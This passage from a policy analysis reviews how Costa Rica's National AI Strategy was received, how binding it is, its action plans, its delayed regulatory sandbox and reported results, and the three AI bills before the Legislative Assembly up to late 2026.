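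The company figures mostly support the case for adopting AI quickly, while MICITT took its principles and risk levels from public bodies. The ministry already wanted a strategy by 2021, when it took up the IDB's project, and the draft's bibliography lists the press release as consulted in August 2023. The ministry could have found the Microsoft figures after making its decision and used them to support it, though the forecasts may have helped to persuade ministers that a strategy was worth having.

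## How the strategy was received and whether it can be enforced

Jorge Umaña Cubillo, who teaches public administration at the University of Costa Rica, assessed the finished strategy in a paper for *Memoria de las Jornadas de Investigación y Análisis IA* (2025), published by Prosic, the university's programme on the information society. He coordinated the presidency's open data policy from 2014 to 2018 and has since advised the mayor's office in San José. He compared the strategy with the Ibero-American Charter on AI, which the 23 member states of a regional body for public administration approved in November 2023.

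Umaña Cubillo found that MICITT had followed the charter closely on research incentives, training, public services and infrastructure, and he called the strategy a significant advance. He also praised its aim of spreading the benefits of AI across the country.

His doubts were about who would carry out the strategy. MICITT was to lead through the National Digital Government Agency and the cybersecurity directorate, and the new chapter on risk depended on both, but he wrote that neither was yet in place in November 2024. He also called for secure funding, clear responsibilities and a way to measure whether public bodies met their targets.

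Some of this criticism is out of date. The volume came out in September 2025, but Umaña Cubillo was describing the situation ten months earlier, before MICITT issued an action plan with indicators and responsible bodies. His point about money still stands. Daniel Rodríguez Maffioli, a technology lawyer, made a similar one in the same volume, recommending that any AI law set aside resources for the strategy. He has been a consultant to UNESCO, the OECD and the IDB, so he is closer to the strategy's backers than most critics would be.

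### Whom the strategy binds

SUTEL had read the March draft as a guide, and Ávalos described the final text similarly in Prosic's volume. He wrote that the strategy provides for compulsory guidelines for central government and recommendations for autonomous institutions, municipalities, the courts, the Legislative Assembly and the electoral tribunal. As an autonomous institution, the social security fund therefore falls outside the compulsory part. The ministry also recommended, but did not require, that other sectors adopt a framework for managing risks.

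Even in central government, the duty would come from the future guidelines, not the strategy. This is hard to reconcile with the 2026 slides in which Salazar and Bogantes called the strategy a "directriz" for the whole state.

Probably no decree or directive gave the strategy legal force after its launch. Ávalos would probably have mentioned one in his end-of-term report, MICITT's *Informe Final de Gestión de la Dirección de Investigación, Desarrollo e Innovación* (2026), though he may have left it out. Under the standard form's heading for changes, including legal ones, that affected the department, he described only the ministry's reorganisation of September 2024. Elsewhere he called the strategy an enabling framework.

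### Reporting, money and penalties

The strategy has no legal force, so it depends on supervision and funding, both of which are weak. The October edition mentions neither the executive committee proposed in March nor an outside evaluator. Companies therefore face no consequences, and a public body that misses a target risks only an unfavorable mention in MICITT's own annual report.

In the action plan, MICITT undertook to design a mechanism in 2026 for checking whether developers and users of AI meet ethical and technical standards. It would then assess ten institutions that year and another ten in 2027. This commitment is useful and is the closest thing to an inspection, but the ministry attached no consequence to a bad result. It is also not clear that any of the twenty institutions would be private companies.

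The plan also gives no cost or source of funds for any action, though MICITT listed an objective, indicator, baseline, target, responsible body and any partner for each. Each body must presumably pay from its ordinary budget, which makes the actions easy to postpone.

In the same end-of-term report, MICITT reviewed another non-binding plan, the National Bioeconomy Strategy. It blamed the plan's slow progress on a lack of binding governance, poor leadership in key sectors, a lack of lasting funding and the exclusion of the finance ministry and the central bank, and it recommended a stronger, more binding arrangement. The AI strategy shares at least two of these weaknesses, the lack of binding governance and of dedicated funding, although its action plan gives the finance ministry a small role.

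### The two action plans

The first version of MICITT's *Plan de Acción Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025) appeared in March 2025, five months after the strategy's launch. Several actions had no responsible body. For three farming projects, including one to help 7,000 families trace their cattle, the ministry listed the responsible body only as "en proceso de formalización" (being formalised). Some targets were still "to be defined".

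By August, the rural development institute had taken on all three farming projects. MICITT had also brought in many more public bodies, including the planning, finance and transport ministries, the state insurer, the electricity company and the tourism institute. These changes partly address Umaña Cubillo's complaint about unclear responsibilities.

The new commitments vary widely in ambition. The state insurer was to draw up its own AI policy in 2025 and revise it in each of the next two years. The electricity company has until 2027 to design one, while the transport ministry promised only an internally approved draft. The finance ministry undertook to attend 90 activities a year on drafting the ethical framework. That would be about one every four days, so the figure is probably a percentage entered as a number.

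Most indicators in the strategy's first axis, on ethical and responsible AI, count documents, so a ministry can meet these targets by approving a policy, even if its staff never read it. The farming and training targets are better in this respect because they count the people or businesses reached.

### The regulatory sandbox

The promise of a regulatory sandbox shows how a target can slip without anybody formally missing it. A sandbox is a supervised setting in which companies try out AI products before the government sets the rules for them. Officials watch the trial for harm and use the results to decide what rules the product needs.

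In the consultation draft of March 2024, MICITT promised to set up a sandbox for testing products that year. The March 2025 action plan still listed a working sandbox as the expected result, but the only target was a management model, a document on how to run the sandbox, due in 2025. The ministry kept the same target in the August revision.

Ávalos gave two slightly different accounts of the project on 30 April 2026. In the covering letter to his end-of-term report, he wrote that the department had begun to design the sandbox. In the report itself, he wrote that the department had designed one and that the project was under way. He added that the work had started with a workshop of more than 40 public, private and academic participants. He named no product that had entered a trial, and he advised his successor to prioritise putting the sandbox into operation. It was evidently not yet operating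 more than a year after the original deadline.

The reorganisation may explain part of the delay. It merged separate units under Ávalos a month before the strategy's launch, and he described high staff turnover and a difficult learning period. The law may be another obstacle. Ávalos recommended framework legislation for sandboxes in several sectors, which would make it easier for regulators to relax existing rules during a trial.

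### What the ministry says it has delivered

The Comptroller General requires outgoing officials to write end-of-term reports, so Ávalos's does not replace the annual progress report that the strategy promised. In it, he claimed that the strategy had set in motion more than a hundred actions in public bodies, but he did not check them against the action plan's targets. His list of AI projects covers training, the sandbox, AILA, two policy dialogues and an OECD toolkit to help governments apply its AI principles. The list omits the mechanism for checking compliance, which his department was due to design that year.

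Costa Rica led the work on the toolkit, which drew more than €500,000 from foreign governments and other backers. That work is an achievement under the strategy's international leadership axis, although the toolkit is also non-binding.

Ávalos reported that more than 5,000 people had received AI training, but some of them probably work for other governments. In his covering letter, that total includes an IDB course for about 2,000 public officials from across Latin America and the Caribbean. Elsewhere in the report, he lists the course separately.

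Only a few results can be compared with a target. The August plan called for 100 farming businesses to benefit from specialised technology in 2025, and a programme called Agroboost reached 87 that year. If this is the programme MICITT had in mind, it came close to the target.

MICITT also cites international rankings, saying that Costa Rica came fifth in the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index, ahead of Mexico and Argentina, and won recognition in indices from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, and Stanford University. Ávalos gave no score or year for the first index and no position in the other two. He took the results as a sign that the strategy's approach was sound.

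That reading is generous, because a country's place in such an index also depends on its universities, companies and internet connections, most of which existed before the strategy. Ávalos highlighted the country's progress on "strategic vision" in the Oxford Insights index, but a government can improve that score by publishing a strategy, whether or not it carries it out. He also reported that Costa Rica fell from 56th to 72nd in the Global Innovation Index between 2020 and 2025.

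### The case for flexible rules

MICITT's preference for guidance over law is deliberate. In Prosic's volume, Ávalos argued that Costa Rica needs a legal framework that does not hold back the use of AI. He wanted human supervision for high-risk systems, such as those used in health care or hiring, and more automation for lower-risk ones. He thought the sandbox would provide the evidence for flexible rules.

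Rodríguez Maffioli argued in more detail that AI changes so quickly that a detailed law may soon be out of date. He cited the 2011 data protection law as one that is still in force but has little practical effect. A law might also require something impossible, he argued, such as an exact explanation from a model whose workings nobody can fully trace. He added that regulators without money or trained staff could not enforce such a law, and that much of the infrastructure and many of the offenders are abroad.

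These reasons support writing a law carefully more than they support doing without one. The ministry found in 2022 that the data protection law was outdated and lacked penalties, and guidance has no penalties at all. Flexible regulation also depends on somebody collecting evidence and changing the rules in response. Rodríguez Maffioli recognized this and proposed a technical council within MICITT, with members from several sectors, to do research and issue rules. While the sandbox is not running, the ministry has no binding rules and lacks the evidence that was supposed to make flexible regulation work better than they would.

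Bogantes has since called for a common international safety baseline for AI. She proposed it with Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, after the UN's first global dialogue on AI (Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, in *La IA avanza más rápido que sus reglas*). Such a minimum standard is compatible with flexible rules above it.

### The three AI bills

Deputies have been working on laws that would bind companies directly. Critics often say these bills regulate too much, the opposite of the complaint about the strategy. In January 2025, Rodríguez Maffioli reviewed the three bills before the Assembly, and the table gives his account of the texts as they stood then.

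| Bill | Main duties | His assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 23.771, on regulating AI | Impact assessment before use for systems that could seriously affect rights, equity or safety; some technical criteria left to SUTEL | Sound general framework, but vague about which systems need an assessment; SUTEL would need money and specialists |
| 23.919, on promoting responsible AI | Risk management, with prior checks for high-risk uses | Orderly and open to regulatory experiments, but so detailed that it could soon be obsolete |
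| 24.484, on implementing AI systems | Transparency towards users, data protection, risk management, prior authorisation in "primary impact zones", and a ban on training AI on protected works | List of zones too long; training ban lacks exceptions for research, parody or criticism |

He thought all three borrowed from the European Union's AI Act without adapting it to Costa Rica, and that nobody had studied their costs and benefits. He also objected that each required some form of authorisation, study or registration before sensitive uses, which he said even the AI Act did not. His claim about the AI Act is overstated, because the Act requires companies to assess high-risk systems before selling them and to register many of them in a European database.

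The ministry disagreed with all three bills. Ávalos called them restrictive but did not say in his short paper which provisions he meant.

The Assembly also consulted the public universities. The Instituto Tecnológico de Costa Rica (2025), known as TEC, adopted an opinion on bill 24.484 on 5 February 2025, its *Pronunciamiento sobre el proyecto de ley Expediente N.° 23.919* (2025) on 7 May, and an opinion on bill 23.771 on 13 August. By then deputies had prepared substitute texts for bills 23.919 and 23.771. TEC's governing council ordinarily considers only whether a bill would affect the university's autonomy, although it may comment on other points (Instituto Tecnológico de Costa Rica). Its opinions are therefore a poor guide to what TEC's AI researchers think.

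Bill 24.484 has changed the most. On 23 October 2025, deputies in committee approved a substitute text that dropped the ban on training AI on protected works without permission, along with three related provisions. Debrús Jiménez (2026), in *Derechos de autor frente a la IA en pañales*, attributed the change to a request from MICITT. That would be consistent with the ministry's view of the bills, but Rodríguez Maffioli was also a critic and had put his objections to the Assembly in January.

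The rest of the bill would still go much further than the strategy. The substitute text, Asamblea Legislativa de Costa Rica's *Ley para la Implementación de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial (IA)* (2025), would be compulsory throughout the country. It would also cover foreign companies that supply AI systems in Costa Rica or whose activities have significant effects there. The government would decide in later regulations how the law applies to these companies, and enforcing it against them would depend on cooperation from other countries.

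None of the three bills appears to have become law by late 2026, and other groups have proposed alternatives. In August, campaigners submitted a proposal on AI and robotics to the Assembly's office for citizens' initiatives, aiming to protect human dignity and reduce existential risk (Murillo, 2026, *Presentan proyecto de ley para gobernanza de IA y robótica*). A month later, a chamber of blockchain and AI businesses proposed a framework law on AI and digital assets, which its president, Stephanie Sánchez, is promoting (Murillo, 2026, *Cámara tecnológica propone ley para regular IA y criptoactivos en Costa Rica*). At least some companies, then, would accept binding rules in return for clarity, or would like to help write them.

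### The strategy under the new government

President Laura Fernández took office in May 2026, with more than a year of the strategy remaining. The handover in Ávalos's department does not seem to have been smooth. His report, dated 30 April, a week before he left, has "N/A" in the spaces for his successor's name and the date of a handover meeting.

The new government has since announced its own AI projects. La Nación reported in *Costa Rica y Google anuncian alianza para intensificar uso de inteligencia artificial* that the government had signed a cooperation agreement with Google to increase the use of AI in public services. The newspaper later covered the ministry's explanation of the agreement's terms in *Micitt detalla alcances y plazo del acuerdo firmado*. In November, Umaña Rojas (2026) reported in *Micitt desarrolla un asistente con IA que le guiaría en trámites públicos* that the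 ministry was developing an assistant to guide people through official paperwork from 2027.

Both projects fit the strategy's axis on smart government, but Fernández's ministers could have started either of them without a strategy. How the assistant works will be better evidence of whether the ministry is following the strategy. To respect the transparency principle, the ministry would have to label the assistant clearly and keep another way for people to get help.

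The government also has a newer diagnosis to work from, AILA, whose results came out in September 2026. Its priorities include data governance and digital divides (Murillo 2026, *Evaluación de IA*), though two experts questioned the results within days (Murillo 2026, *Expertos cuestionan resultados de evaluación de Inteligencia Artificial*).
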